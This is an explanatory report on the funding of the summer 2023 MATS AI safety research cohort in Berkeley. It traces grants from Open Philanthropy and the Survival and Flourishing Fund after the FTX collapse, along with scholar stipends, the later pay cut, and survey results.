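# Stipends and funders of the summer 2023 MATS cohort in Berkeley

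## The summer 2023 programme and the shortage of money it faced

The ML Alignment & Theory Scholars programme, or MATS, trains people who want to do research in AI safety, the field that tries to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm. It pairs each newcomer with an established researcher as a mentor and pays the newcomer's costs during a research project. MATS called these newcomers scholars in 2023 and now calls them fellows. Its fourth cohort, in summer 2023, had 60 scholars, most of them in Berkeley, California. They worked with 15 mentors on subjects such as interpretability, the study of what happens inside neural networks, and tests for dangerous abilities in language models.

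The programme had grown quickly from a small pilot. Ryan Kidd, its co-director, told Jacob Haimes, host of the podcast *Into AI Safety*, that the pilot had five participants, including himself, who did two months of research after a six-week part-time reading group. The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF), a grant fund that often pays individuals and small projects working on AI safety, was an early supporter. *April 2023*, the fund's report on its grants since January 2022 (Bergal, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), lists $3,600 in February 2022 for Oliver Zhang, one of the programme's founders, to run a mentorship scheme with the researcher Evan Hubinger. In June 2022 the fund gave MATS $316,000 for an eight-week programme.

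Caleb Parikh, who wrote up the larger grant, argued that junior researchers had had very few ways to try alignment research, and often found mentors only by cold-emailing them or meeting them at conferences. MATS also had many more qualified applicants than places. The one drawback he saw was that an internship inside an organisation leads more naturally to a managed job than MATS does. The fund made this grant a year before the summer 2023 cohort, when MATS had seven mentors. The grant is evidence that the fund had backed MATS, but it doesn't show who paid for that summer.

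### Who ran it

The organisers, SERI MATS (2023), described the programme in their April 2023 call for applications as a joint initiative of the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative (SERI) and the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI). Conjecture, an AI safety company in London, and AI Safety Support, a non-profit, also helped.

According to MATS's *Financial Transparency* page, BERI was its fiscal sponsor until 2024, when MATS began to operate as an independent charity. A fiscal sponsor is a registered charity that receives and holds money for a project without charitable status of its own, so anyone who wanted to fund MATS in 2023 had to pay another organisation.

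That explains why the money went through a second organisation, but not why it went through several. Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving, was then the largest funder of efforts to bring people into AI safety. It supported the fourth cohort through grants to AI Safety Support and, according to its own records, a separate grant to BERI. Nobody seems to have published a reason for the split, but the organisations probably covered different costs. Conjecture certainly did, since Open Philanthropy had paid it in an earlier grant to provide London office space and operations support.

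### From 461 applicants to 25

The programme had three phases. The dates and numbers come from the organisers' own account, *MATS Summer 2023 Retrospective* (Rocket, Gil and colleagues, 2023).

| Phase | Dates | Scholars | Where they worked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 5 to 30 June 2023 | 69 | online |
| Research | 10 July to 1 September 2023 | 60 | 50 in Berkeley, 10 remotely |
| Extension | 18 September 2023 to 1 January 2024 | 25 | 16 in London, 2 in Berkeley, 7 remotely |

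MATS received 461 applications and admitted 69 people to the training phase, about 15%. Applicants applied to particular mentors, and most mentors screened them with demanding tasks. One asked for about ten hours of work on a small open problem in interpretability. Acceptance rates ranged from 0% to 31% depending on the mentor. The mentor with the 0% rate had no applicant who met their standards.

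Training was meant to take ten hours a week for two weeks, then 40 hours a week for two more. It included a discussion course, Alignment 201, but around a quarter of the trainees never attended a session, probably because many mentors had set their own reading.

Nine of the 69 trainees did not continue, leaving 60. Most of the nine were in the streams of two mentors who had planned a second round of selection from the start and told trainees their chances before June. These mentors based their decisions mainly on a short research sprint at the end of June. The drop therefore seems to reflect the quality of the trainees' work, and Rocket and colleagues do not attribute it to a lack of money.

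The 60 scholars who remained made a cohort barely larger than the previous one, which the organisers put at 57 in a reply under the call for applications. It is unclear whether they counted both cohorts at the same stage. MATS told donors in a summary that the programme had grown from 30 scholars to 60 in about two years, and from five mentors to 15. If the 57 is comparable, nearly all of the growth in scholars came before summer 2023.

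Halfway through the research phase, every scholar had to submit a research plan describing a risk from AI, how research might reduce it, and a proposed project. MATS accepted 25 of the 33 scholars who applied for the extension (76%), or roughly one in 18 of the original applicants. It decided mainly on mentors' endorsements, grades for the research plans, and whether the scholar had already found outside funding, typically from the LTFF or Open Philanthropy. Outside funding counted partly because it showed that someone other than MATS had judged the research. Because it counted, a shortage of money at those two funders could affect who stayed on.

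### What came with a place

MATS paid scholars a stipend for living costs, but much of its support came as travel, communal housing and a shared office. The office was next to Constellation, a Berkeley workspace where many AI safety researchers are based, so mentors and speakers could easily drop in. During the extension, scholars in London worked from the London Initiative for Safe AI, an office that MATS's leaders co-founded that September.

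The programme also gave scholars a lot of staff time. Five coaches helped them plan projects, manage their time and think about careers, and did not share what they heard with the mentors who would grade those scholars. A community manager dealt with conflicts and mental health. Scholars could also attend nine workshops, a career fair with 12 organisations and independent researchers, and 23 seminars, which the organisers later decided was too many.

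Rocket and colleagues asked scholars how large a grant would have been worth as much to them as the coaching, which 49 of the 60 scholars used. The average answer was $3,705 and the median was $750. One scholar's answer of $40,000, which the scholar confirmed was not a typing error, raised the average, so the median is the better guide to what a typical scholar thought the coaching was worth.

In its appeal to donors, MATS estimated that the entire programme cost about $35,000 per scholar, excluding staff time. At that price, the number of scholars depended heavily on how much funders were willing to give, and in 2023 they had much less to give than a year earlier.

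### The end of the FTX Future Fund

The FTX Future Fund was part of the charitable arm of FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange founded by Sam Bankman-Fried. It started in February 2022 to improve humanity's long-term prospects, and it made grants quickly. In its first public update, the FTX Future Fund (2022) said its main objective for the year was "bold and decisive tests of new funding models". The two models it had tested most were an open call for applications and regranting, in which people chosen by the fund recommend grants.

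Kidd remembered that in the summer of 2022 "there was capital everywhere" and everyone got their projects funded. That ended in November, when FTX went bankrupt. Some researchers never received money that FTX's fund had promised them, and others tried to return theirs before a court could order them to (Awesome Capital, *Collapse of FTX deprives academics of grants, stokes fears of forced repayment*, 2023).

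*Cryptocurrency Unsafe for AI*, drawing on reporting by The New York Times, puts the total given or promised to over 70 AI-related organisations at more than $530 million. This total is a poor measure of the gap in safety funding, because about $500 million of it was an investment in one AI company, Anthropic. The grants were far smaller, but they had gone to the kinds of small projects and individual researchers that few other funders supported, and these recipients now needed money from elsewhere.

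There were few other funders to turn to. In November 2022 Open Philanthropy paused most new commitments in its longtermist work (work aimed at the far future), which included AI risk. It described the pause as temporary, expected to ask many applicants to wait a month or so, and promised to honour existing commitments. In a separate notice, it invited applications from people who had lost Future Fund money, which added to the demand on its budget. MATS still received support from Open Philanthropy, which dates its funding for the programme's third cohort to that same month.

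The LTFF was shorter of money. Bergal and colleagues report that applications rose from 35 a month in late 2021 to 90 a month in early 2023, while the money available to projects like those it funded shrank. The fund raised its standard at the end of 2022. The new standard would have ruled out 28% of the grants it had made earlier that year. By 3 July 2023, a week before the MATS research phase began, it had $992,870 in reserve and was spending about $1 million a month. It had also put on hold roughly the bottom 40% of the grants that met its standard. Open Philanthropy had supplied about 45% of the LTFF's funding in 2022, so the two were not fully independent sources.

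Many MATS scholars were about to apply to this fund. Thomas Larsen, one of its grantmakers, came to answer their questions about how it made decisions and how short of money it was. MATS also ran a workshop on grant applications and budgets. At the start of the summer, 70% of scholars felt unconfident about writing a grant proposal, and at the end 80% felt confident. This confidence would presumably be of limited help to any scholar whose application was among the 40% on hold.

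### Whether MATS itself lost FTX money

MATS apparently received no FTX funding. Kidd, a MATS director, told Haimes that the programme "never took any FTX funding", but this was a recollection some years later and doesn't rule out a promise of money. No known public record shows that the Future Fund gave or promised MATS a grant.

The fund did support two organisations that handled MATS's money. It recommended grants of $200,000 to AI Safety Support for general funding and $100,000 to BERI to hire a second operations employee. Neither grant was specifically for MATS, but losing either could have made the organisations' work harder.

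The more important effect was probably indirect. MATS had relied on the LTFF and Open Philanthropy before the collapse, and afterwards it had to compete for their money with everyone who had lost Future Fund support. Rocket and colleagues thank Open Philanthropy and the Speculation Grantors of the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which recommends grants for wealthy donors to make, and say that MATS could not have run the summer programme without them.

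Relying on so few funders limited the kinds of research MATS could support as well as the size of the cohort. In a reply to a reader who worried that MATS favoured certain kinds of research, the organisers wrote that funders' preferences partly shaped their choice of mentors. They said they mostly agreed with those preferences but wanted a wider range of funders so that they could back more speculative work.

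### Money or mentors

Rocket and colleagues state that MATS was "funding-constrained" in summer 2023 and that this limited the number of scholars. Each mentor had named the largest number of scholars they were willing to take. MATS could not afford to fill all of those places, so its executive team allocated the places it could fund according to marginal value, meaning how much good one more scholar would do with a particular mentor.

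MATS in effect ranked individual places rather than mentors, and would fund them in order until the money ran out. It might fund four places with an experienced mentor before funding any with a less experienced one, if it thought the first mentor's fourth place was still worth more than the second mentor's first. But each extra place is worth less because the mentor's attention is spread more thinly, so an eighth place with the experienced mentor might well be worth less than a first place with a new one. The ranking relied on the executive team's judgement, and MATS published no formula or scores.

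Yet in the same document the organisers explain their strict selection of applicants by saying that MATS is "principally bottlenecked on mentor time", and they quote their own earlier statement that mentor time is the limiting constraint. Taken literally, this conflicts with the first claim. If money was the limit, at least some mentors would have taken another scholar had MATS been able to pay for one, whereas a limit on mentor time would mean that every mentor was full and MATS did not need to ration places.

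Both claims can be true, because they can apply to different parts of the process. Each mentor can supervise only a limited number of people, which is a good reason to choose those people carefully. Funding then determined how close MATS could get to those limits. Some mentors may have been full while others had room. The mentor who took nobody was not limited by money or time.

Still, money seems to explain better than mentor capacity why the cohort had 60 scholars and not, say, 75. The rationing itself suggests this. Donations through the fundraising site Manifund also let MATS take 8.5 more scholars in the winter 2023-24 cohort, at $22,400 each, which could not have happened if every mentor had been full. This is evidence about the later cohort, but it would be odd if mentors had had no room in July and then plenty in the winter. MATS was asking for donations when it described itself as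 short of funds, so it had some reason to stress the point.

Money seems to have had less effect on the number of mentors. In a reply to readers, the organisers said they had turned down only about two people who offered to be mentors. More money would therefore have paid for larger groups of scholars under much the same mentors, unless MATS had also found new ones. The number of extra scholars cannot be worked out, because MATS has not published how many places its mentors offered to fill.

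## What the funders' grant records show

Public records show about $2.55 million in grants that probably paid for the summer 2023 cohort. Open Philanthropy supplied about two-thirds of it, through AI Safety Support and BERI. The rest came from Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, through the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF). The records list each grant's amount and recipient and briefly describe its purpose. They don't include budgets or bank transfers, so nobody can use them to trace a particular dollar from a funder to a scholar.

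### Open Philanthropy's grants

For the fourth cohort, Open Philanthropy recommended three grants to AI Safety Support, totalling $1,240,840. It lists another $428,942 for BERI in a separate record, for a total of $1,669,782. Later records date this support to June 2023, the month the training phase began. MATS had planned to give applicants decisions by late May, so it probably admitted most of the cohort before the award was official. Open Philanthropy may have promised the money earlier.

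Open Philanthropy filed the AI Safety Support grants under building the community of people who work on global catastrophic risks, and the BERI grant under risks from advanced AI. Two of its teams may therefore have shared the cost. That would help explain why it split the money between two organisations, although it had also split the third cohort's grants between the same two and filed those under AI risk alone.

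None of the MATS grant records mentions stipends, although Open Philanthropy sometimes specified them in its grants. Longterm Wiki's *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative*, a copy of an older grant record, lists $210,000 for BERI "to provide stipends" for a different summer fellowship, run by SERI. The MATS grants supported the whole programme, whose costs included stipends.

The size of a later grant is a better clue to how the two organisations divided those costs. When MATS (2023) invited applications for the winter 2023-24 cohort, it promised a $12,000 stipend from AI Safety Support. Open Philanthropy gave AI Safety Support $732,631 for that cohort, enough for 61 such stipends, and MATS cohorts had about 60 scholars at the time. AI Safety Support's grant was therefore probably for stipends and little else, while BERI paid for things like housing, offices and staff. If they divided the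 costs the same way in summer, most of the $1,240,840 was for stipends too. It comes to about $20,700 per scholar, roughly what MATS had paid earlier scholars.

Open Philanthropy gave much more for the cohorts before and after this one. For the third cohort, it gave AI Safety Support $1,538,000 in November 2022, as recorded in *AI Safety Support — SERI MATS Program* (2022) by Good Ventures, the foundation that funds much of what Open Philanthropy recommends. Open Philanthropy also gave BERI $2,047,268 for that cohort, and its *Conjecture — SERI MATS (2023)* (2023) lists another $245,000 for the cohort's London extension.

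The largest entry for the winter after the summer programme is Good Ventures' *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative — MATS (November 2023)* (2023), at $2,641,368. It doesn't name a cohort, but its date suggests the winter one. Open Philanthropy's *AI Safety Support — MATS Program 6.0 + 7.0* (2024) and *MATS Research — MATS Program 6.0 + 7.0* (2024) cover the following two cohorts together. MATS Research is the programme's own charity.

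| Cohort | AI Safety Support | BERI or MATS Research | Conjecture | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Third, winter 2022-23 | $1,538,000 | $2,047,268 | $245,000 | $3,830,268 |
| Fourth, summer 2023 | $1,240,840 | $428,942 | none listed | $1,669,782 |
| Fifth, winter 2023-24 | $732,631 | $2,641,368 | none listed | $3,373,999 |
| Sixth and seventh together | $2,381,609 | $3,382,029 | none listed | $5,763,638 |

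Open Philanthropy's grants for the summer 2023 cohort, MATS's fourth, add up to less than half of what it gave for the third cohort and about half of what it gave for the fifth. From the third cohort to the fourth, AI Safety Support's share fell by 19% and BERI's by 79%.

This fits MATS's account that it was short of money that summer after FTX collapsed, but it doesn't prove that Open Philanthropy turned down a larger request. BERI may have had money left over from the third cohort's large grant, or Open Philanthropy may have known that another funder would help. SFF's money did go to BERI, which had the shortfall.

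### How to read SFF's table

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (2023) published its grants for the second half of 2023 in a table that combines two rounds, its own and that of Lightspeed Grants, a fast grant scheme that opened in June 2023 under the non-profit Lightcone Infrastructure. Tallinn was the largest funder of both rounds. The three figures in the MATS row add up to $1,230,818, but MATS was due only $885,000.

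SFF makes its ordinary grants through its "S-Process", short for "Simulation Process". Six recommenders took part in this round. For each application, the recommenders specified how much good additional money would do at each level of funding. An algorithm then took the recommenders in turn and assigned money to the applications that each valued most at the margin. The recommenders discussed the results and revised their figures. The funders decided how far to defer to each recommender and could adjust the final amounts.

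A speculation grant pays an applicant before the funding round has finished. SFF gives people called speculation grantors a balance from which they can make grants quickly. It later subtracts the speculation grant from the amount the round recommends for the same applicant, who receives any remainder. If the speculation grant is larger than the recommendation, the applicant keeps it and receives nothing more from the round.

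Many applicants had applied to both the Lightspeed and SFF rounds, so the organisers fixed Lightspeed's amounts first and used them as an input to SFF's round to avoid accidentally giving anyone too much. Lightspeed also divided its grants into two tranches. For four grantees, including MATS, SFF applied a special rule: the speculation grant replaced both the SFF recommendation and the second Lightspeed tranche. The grantee would still receive any first tranche in addition to the speculation grant.

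The rule is easier to see beside another of the four, a research group called Orthogonal, which did have a first tranche.

| | MATS | Orthogonal |
|---|---|---|
| Lightspeed recommendation | $297,818 | $493,000 |
| of which first tranche | $0 | $438,000 |
| of which second tranche | $297,818 | $55,000 |
| SFF recommendation | $48,000 | $0 |
| Speculation grant | $885,000 | $275,000 |
| Amount due: speculation grant plus first tranche | $885,000 | $713,000 |

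MATS's speculation grant was the largest in the table and more than two and a half times the $345,818 total recommended in the two rounds. SFF doesn't explain the difference. The recommenders had a limited budget and may have seen little reason to recommend money for a programme that already had it.

SFF also classifies the $297,818 in two ways, as a Lightspeed recommendation in its total of what the round recommended and as part of the speculation grant in its total of what the funders would pay out. Both are reasonable ways to avoid counting the money twice, but only the second shows its source.

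The $885,000 went to BERI as general support, so SFF didn't restrict it to one cohort. Rocket and colleagues thank the speculation grantors for helping them run the summer programme and keep staff essential to the retrospective. Presumably part of the grant paid for the summer programme, and part may have paid salaries after it ended.

### Whether Lightspeed paid any of the stipends

Lightspeed probably didn't pay any of the scholars' stipends, even though $297,818 appears under its name. Under SFF's rule, Lightspeed made no separate payment to the main programme, and its timetable fits the cohort's badly.

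Lightcone Infrastructure told most applicants in *Launching Lightspeed Grants (Apply by July 6th)* to expect an answer around the start of August. One applicant later quoted a 29 July email to over 200 people that gave 14 August as the likely date for decisions and the end of August for payment. The cohort's research phase ended on 1 September. SERI MATS had promised stipends in April, two months before Lightspeed opened. A late grant can repay money already spent, but MATS could hardly have counted on this one when deciding how many scholars it could afford.

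For a faster response, applicants could ask Lightspeed for a "venture grant" and hear back within 14 days, which would have been early enough for the research phase. In this round, SFF's speculation grantors made the venture grants from their SFF balances. MATS's $885,000 could have started as an application to Lightspeed, though no public record confirms this. If it did, someone might well remember it as a Lightspeed grant. Either way, the money came from SFF's speculation programme, and MATS thanked the speculation grantors, not Lightspeed.

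The $316,000 grant to MATS mentioned in the launch post could also be mistaken for a Lightspeed grant. The LTFF made it in June 2022, a year before Lightspeed existed. Oliver Habryka, who wrote the post, included it in a list of past LTFF and SFF grants that he thought were particularly good.

A direct statement from MATS or a scholar that Lightspeed paid the stipends would outweigh these arguments, but no such public statement is known. Where MATS does name a payer, it names AI Safety Support. In its *Frequently Asked Questions* for summer 2024, MATS says that it "cannot provide any funding" itself and that AI Safety Support has offered the stipend. It also tells scholars to treat the money, for tax purposes, as a private grant from AI Safety Support, "not MATS".

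These statements are about the two cohorts after summer 2023, so the arrangement could have been different that summer. But AI Safety Support was already receiving money for MATS. SFF's table lists no grant to AI Safety Support, though SFF had not yet filled in the receiving charity for many grants to individuals. If AI Safety Support paid the summer stipends, the money most likely came from Open Philanthropy.

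MATS's appeal to donors supports the same conclusion. In it, MATS names Open Philanthropy and SFF as sources of its own funding, and mentions Lightspeed only as one of several funders of alumni who went on to do independent research. *Scaling sparse feature circuit finding for in-context learning* (2025), a paper by scholars from a later cohort, describes MATS as "sponsored by Open-Philanthropy". The paper is weak evidence about 2023, since funding could have changed between the two cohorts. An acknowledgement in a paper from the summer 2023 cohort would be much stronger.

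Lightspeed did fund work close to the programme. SFF's table includes $282,300 for MATS London Ltd, also through BERI, with $185,300 in the first tranche and $97,000 in the second. No speculation grant replaced this one, so the money came from Lightspeed. It may well have supported the extension at the London office. MATS's *Summer 2023* lists letting scholars continue their projects as one of the extension's purposes.

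Lightspeed's $282,300 grant was also close in size to the $245,000 that Open Philanthropy gave Conjecture for the previous London extension. Open Philanthropy's records show no equivalent grant for the summer cohort, so Lightspeed may have taken over much the same costs. SFF lists the grant's purpose only as general support. If any of the money went to scholars for living costs, it would have been during the extension, not the summer in Berkeley.

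Lightspeed also made grants to individuals, two of whom seem to have been mentors that summer. The table lists $269,200 for "Hebbar Cognition Theory" and $87,000 for "Dupuis Cyborg Cognition", which match Vivek Hebbar and Nicholas Kees Dupuis in name and subject. SFF left it to a later Lightspeed announcement to explain what the grants were for. A mentor could have used such a grant to pay a scholar, but these grants seem more likely to have paid for the mentors' own research, since MATS had already promised its scholars stipends.

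### What the cohort cost

Someone commenting on the retrospective, who was assessing the cost-effectiveness of various projects, asked for the total cost of the summer, including preparation but not the extension. MATS does not seem to have answered. The closest figure is its estimate for donors of about $35,000 per scholar, excluding staff time, or $2.1 million for 60 scholars.

The known funding was $1,669,782 from Open Philanthropy and $885,000 through SFF, a total of $2,554,782, or about $42,600 per scholar. Subtracting the $2.1 million leaves roughly $455,000 for staff. MATS told donors that it had eight full-time employees, so that would be about $57,000 each for a programme that ran twice a year. These figures are fairly consistent, with no obvious gap that a large unknown funder must have filled.

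Open Philanthropy's money alone would have covered only 47 scholars at $35,000 each, with nothing left for staff. This is good evidence for MATS's statement that it also needed the speculation grant.

The fit could still be partly coincidence. MATS may have spent some of SFF's general support on other things, or used money left over from the third cohort. Small donors may have added to the total. The $35,000 is a rounded average, and the ten scholars who worked remotely presumably cost less than those who needed housing in Berkeley. MATS described the figure as covering the entire programme, but it is unclear whether that includes any extension costs.

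Even with SFF's grant, known funding for the summer cohort was about $1 million less than Open Philanthropy alone had given AI Safety Support and BERI for the third cohort. If that cohort's 57 scholars are comparable with the summer's 60, known funding per scholar fell by about a third, from $62,900 to $42,600. MATS seems to have kept the cohort about the same size by spending less on each scholar or drawing on money it already had.

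An extra scholar cost MATS less than the average, probably because it didn't need another seminar series or team of coaches for each one. MATS later put the cost of an extra scholar at $22,400 for winter 2023-24 and an estimated $24,400 for summer 2024. At the winter figure, 15 more scholars would have cost $336,000, slightly less than the $345,818 that Lightspeed and SFF recommended and the speculation grant replaced. Even if the funders had paid that $345,818 in addition to the speculation grant, it would have come too late to enlarge the summer cohort.

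## What scholars were paid

Scholars in summer 2023 probably received $12,800 for the research phase and between $4,000 and $6,000 for training. This is an estimate because MATS has never published the total and has given three inconsistent figures for the stipend. No scholar or member of staff seems to have said publicly how much scholars actually received.

### The published figures

In the April call for applications, SERI MATS (2023) promised a stipend for completing each phase but gave only the amounts "historically" paid, $6,000 for training and $16,000 for research. In its call for the previous cohort, SERI MATS had told applicants that the LTFF would pay those same amounts. Someone applying in April could reasonably have expected $22,000 in total, although the organisers hadn't committed to it.

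MATS published the other two figures after the summer. In its retrospective on the winter 2023-24 cohort, MATS gave the summer rate as $40 an hour and explained why it then cut the rate to $30. In a later analysis of alumni careers, MATS gave the summer 2023 stipend as $4,800 a month.

The planned training came to 100 hours, and eight weeks of full-time research is 320 hours. MATS counts a month as 160 hours, so $4,800 a month is $30 an hour.

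| Basis | Training | Research | Both phases | Bill for 69 trainees and 60 scholars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $4,800 a month ($30 an hour) | $3,000 | $9,600 | $12,600 | $783,000 |
| $40 an hour | $4,000 | $12,800 | $16,800 | $1,044,000 |
| "Historical" amounts | $6,000 | $16,000 | $22,000 | $1,374,000 |

The $4,800 figure is probably a mistake. It is the same as the rate MATS gave for the following winter, and MATS mentioned it only in passing, in a sentence that refers back to the winter retrospective. If it were right, MATS would not have cut the rate after the summer, yet MATS publicly defended that cut and explained in detail how it chose the new rate.

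The historical amounts are harder to dismiss. If the earlier cohort worked the same hours, it received $60 an hour for training and $50 for research. A summer rate of $40 would then mean that MATS had already cut the summer scholars' pay by 20% for research and by a third for training. MATS doesn't seem to have announced a cut, but one would fit a programme that was short of money. The $40 may also have applied only to research, since MATS described it as the rate for the "8-week" programme, and trainees may still have received $6,000.

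### The stipend bill

If everyone received the full amount for both phases, the stipends cost about $1.04 million at $40 an hour, or $1.37 million at the historical amounts. Both estimates use headcounts and planned hours, and exclude the extension. The total would have been lower if anyone worked part-time or left before completing a phase.

The number of trainees is also slightly uncertain. In its call for winter applications, MATS (2023) wrote that 22 people had completed the previous training phase under Neel Nanda, an interpretability mentor, and that nine had gone on to research. So 13 people in his stream alone stopped after training, but the official headcounts fell by only nine across the whole programme. Perhaps some of the 22 trained without pay and MATS left them out of the 69, or perhaps a few scholars joined after training. The discrepancy hardly affects the total cost, since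 four more paid trainees would add just $16,000 at $40 an hour.

Open Philanthropy gave AI Safety Support $1,240,840 for the cohort, about $197,000 more than the lower total and $133,000 less than the higher one. At the old $6,000 for each trainee and $40 an hour for scholars' research, the total would have been $1,182,000, within 5% of the grant.

The winter cohort's stipend rates are known, so we can use it to check that match. Stipends for its 63 scholars at $12,000 each and 24 paid trainees at $4,800 each come to $871,200, while Open Philanthropy gave AI Safety Support $732,631. Donors on Manifund paid for 8.5 of those scholars, whose stipends would account for $102,000 of the gap. The grant covers about 95% of the remaining $769,200, so it still looks like money for stipends once the trainees are counted.

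The grant is still weak evidence about the summer rate, because Open Philanthropy may have set the amount before MATS set the rate, and AI Safety Support may have kept some of the money for its own costs. The grant does make $30 an hour look less likely, since at that rate AI Safety Support would have had about $458,000 left over.

### Who paid

AI Safety Support most likely paid the stipends, though MATS has explicitly said so only for later cohorts. In April, SERI MATS thanked the organization for its support but didn't describe what it had done.

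The winter retrospective comes closest to settling who paid the summer stipends. In it, MATS again named AI Safety Support as the source of the winter stipends and gave the summer rate in the next sentence. This suggests that the same arrangement held in the summer, but MATS didn't say so.

The LTFF is the other possible funder, since it had offered to pay the previous cohort. It may not have been the only source of stipends even then, because Open Philanthropy was also funding AI Safety Support for that cohort. The LTFF's reserve in July 2023 would not have covered the summer's stipends at $40 an hour, even if the fund had spent it on nothing else.

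A discussion under the April call is also weak evidence against the LTFF as the funder. One commenter thought that people working with the mentor John Wentworth would need an LTFF grant to start the research phase. Someone replied that his scholars had only ever needed LTFF money for the extension, and that the programme otherwise treated them like everyone else.

### The argument over the cut

When MATS announced the winter stipend, a reader complained that the program would pay $12,000 for nine weeks of training and research, whereas "last year's program" had paid $16,000 for seven weeks of full-time research. The reader calculated a 41% fall in weekly pay and blamed funding.

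By MATS's own account the rate fell by 25%, from $40 an hour to $30. Most of the disagreement comes from the starting point. The reader started from the historical $16,000, which is probably not what the summer scholars received. From $50 an hour to $30 is a fall of 40%, so the reader may have been measuring two cuts at once, one before the summer cohort and one after it. (The reader also seems to have miscounted the winter programme, which ran for ten weeks.)

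MATS replied that it had asked alumni how much they would have needed to take part, and that the median was "quite low" even excluding those who answered zero. In the same announcement, MATS also described itself as "funding constrained" and asked for donations. The shortage of money gave MATS a reason to pay less, and the survey persuaded it that it could.

MATS later estimated that the lower rate had let it accept about 18 more winter scholars. This is right if only stipends count. At $40 an hour, the $871,200 would have paid the same 24 trainees and about 45 scholars instead of 63. But MATS put the full cost of an extra winter scholar, including things like housing and meals, at $22,400. If the total budget had been fixed, the cut would have paid for about 11 more scholars. The estimate of 18 therefore holds only if the money for the other costs would have been available anyway.

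### What alumni said they would accept

In the survey that informed the cut, alumni said they would have taken part for an average of $2,160 a month, or $13.50 an hour, and 35% would have come for nothing. Without that 35%, the average was $3,486 a month. MATS and AI Safety Support chose $4,800 because it would have satisfied 85% of the alumni and was still more than comparable academic programmes paid. Constellation then chose the same rate for its own winter programmes. In the later career survey, 30% of alumni said they would have taken part without a stipend.

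MATS asked some of the alumni why their answers were so low. They mentioned savings, other funding, jobs they could return to, the free housing and food, and an expectation that moving into AI safety would pay badly. One would have come unpaid but valued the stipend as a sign that "this is a serious programme that expects to get serious people".

Several of these reasons describe people who can afford a badly paid summer. People with debts or a family to support are probably less likely to have attended, and this is the main weakness of the survey. Suppose 30 of 100 strong candidates can't come for less than $8,000 a month. If the stipend is $6,400, those 30 stay away, and a survey of the other 70 would show that $6,400 is enough for everybody. The result would be the same if 60 had stayed away. MATS acknowledged this survivorship bias and replied that it would arise however high the stipend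 was. That is true, and it is a reason to survey people who declined a place or never applied.

The survey is better evidence on the narrower question of what cutting the stipend would do, because people who would come for $40 an hour but not for $30 were in the programme and MATS could ask them. The averages understate the risk of a cut. If $4,800 would have satisfied 85% of alumni, it would not have satisfied the other 15%, or nine people in a cohort of 60. The true number could well be higher, because alumni answered knowing how useful the programme had been to them, and applicants have to decide without knowing that.

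MATS had many more good applicants than places, so it could easily have made up for losing nine people, and it concluded that it could pay less without harming the quality of its applicants. But it also defends its demanding selection process by arguing that most of its impact comes from a small number of exceptional scholars. If so, the effect of the cut depends on who the nine are. Exceptional candidates presumably have the best-paid alternatives, and Rocket and colleagues found that 41% of scholars in the summer cohort might otherwise have been working at a tech company.

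There is no sign that the lower winter stipend seriously harmed the program. MATS received 429 applications for the winter, compared with 461 for the summer. The share of scholars who had a PhD or were studying for one rose from 23% to 28%, and mentors' average support for their scholars' research continuing was 8.1 out of 10 in both cohorts. These comparisons don't isolate the effect of the stipend, because the mentors had changed and Constellation was running a competing fellowship that winter. MATS had heard of one person who didn't apply because of the lower stipend, but people who are put off rarely report it.

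In Nanda's winter training phase, 24 trainees received $4,800 each, and another 15 took part without a stipend because MATS couldn't fund them.

### What MATS pays now

MATS was still paying close to $30 an hour for most of 2026. It offered $15,000 for 12 weeks that summer and $5,000 a month for its autumn cohort (MATS, 2026). Both work out at $31.25 an hour for full-time research.

For the cohort that starts in January 2027, MATS offers $1,600 a week, or $19,200 for 12 weeks of 40 hours. That is $40 an hour, the same as in summer 2023 before adjusting for inflation. Fellows who work fewer hours or weeks receive proportionally less. MATS also covers travel, housing, office space, and weekday lunches and dinners, and offers up to $16,000 a month for computing on technical projects.

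Scholars who stay for the extension, which now lasts six or 12 months, will receive $7,680 a month, or $48 an hour. MATS now arranges this funding itself, so scholars no longer need to find an outside funder.

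## What the cohort produced

The cohort's clearest results are its research papers. MATS lists 18 but omits at least one important paper. The programme's effect on its scholars' careers is much harder to judge, because most of the evidence comes from surveys of people who chose to answer.

### What scholars and mentors thought

At the end of the research phase, Rocket and colleagues asked scholars how likely they were to recommend MATS to a friend or colleague. The average answer was 8.9 out of 10, and nobody answered below 6. These ratings show that scholars liked the programme, but not how much it helped them. A better measure of that is how they thought their summer would have compared without MATS. All 17 scholars who answered this question thought they would have spent their time less usefully, and eight of them said "much less usefully". The question was optional, though, and 17 is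 under a third of the cohort.

Mentors rated how strongly they supported each scholar's research continuing. A 10 meant they would be very disappointed if it stopped, a 5 meant they were unsure, and a 1 meant stopping would be fine. The average rating was 8.1. Mentors rated 94% of scholars 7 or higher and 46% of scholars 9 or 10.

A reader objected to the 94% in the organisers' summary, arguing that people generally treat 7 and 8 as neutral scores, so the figure showed only that 6% of scholars had failed. The organisers replied that a 5 meant the mentor was undecided. The reader answered that people inflate their scores anyway. A mentor then said they had given 7s and 8s to people they were excited about, and had felt bad giving anything higher unless it was obviously justified.

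This matters because 48% of the scores were 7s or 8s. The reader's objection was reasonable, since the organisers had also summarised the same answers with a "net promoter score", a standard measure that counts 7s and 8s as neutral. But the mentor's comment is direct evidence of what one scorer meant. Mentors were probably enthusiastic about at least half of the projects and mildly in favour of most of the others. They had helped choose the direction of about three-quarters of the projects, so they weren't impartial.

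The organisers thought some scholars were unlikely ever to do research good enough to justify mentoring them, and that a better application process could have identified these people. They didn't say how many there were.

By the end of the summer, 75% of scholars saw their publication record as an obstacle to a career in alignment, the work of making AI systems reliably do what people intend. It was the most common obstacle, named by more scholars than at the start. Rocket and colleagues suggest that scholars may have underestimated it at first, or switched to careers where publications mattered more. Eight weeks is also a short time to publish anything. MATS expected scholars to write their first papers during the extension, but 35 of the 60 didn't take part in it.

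Most of the extension scholars worked at the London Initiative for Safe AI (LISA). According to MATS, the office was also for other AI safety researchers and organisations in London. One alumnus later wrote that joining LISA had led to many other connections, including friends in various research groups.

### What they worked on

About a third of the projects involved evaluations, which test what AI systems can do, or demonstrations of what they might do. About a fifth involved mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out the algorithms inside a neural network. These shares are based on scholars' end-of-summer talks and are approximate, because some projects fell into several categories and some scholars' work didn't appear.

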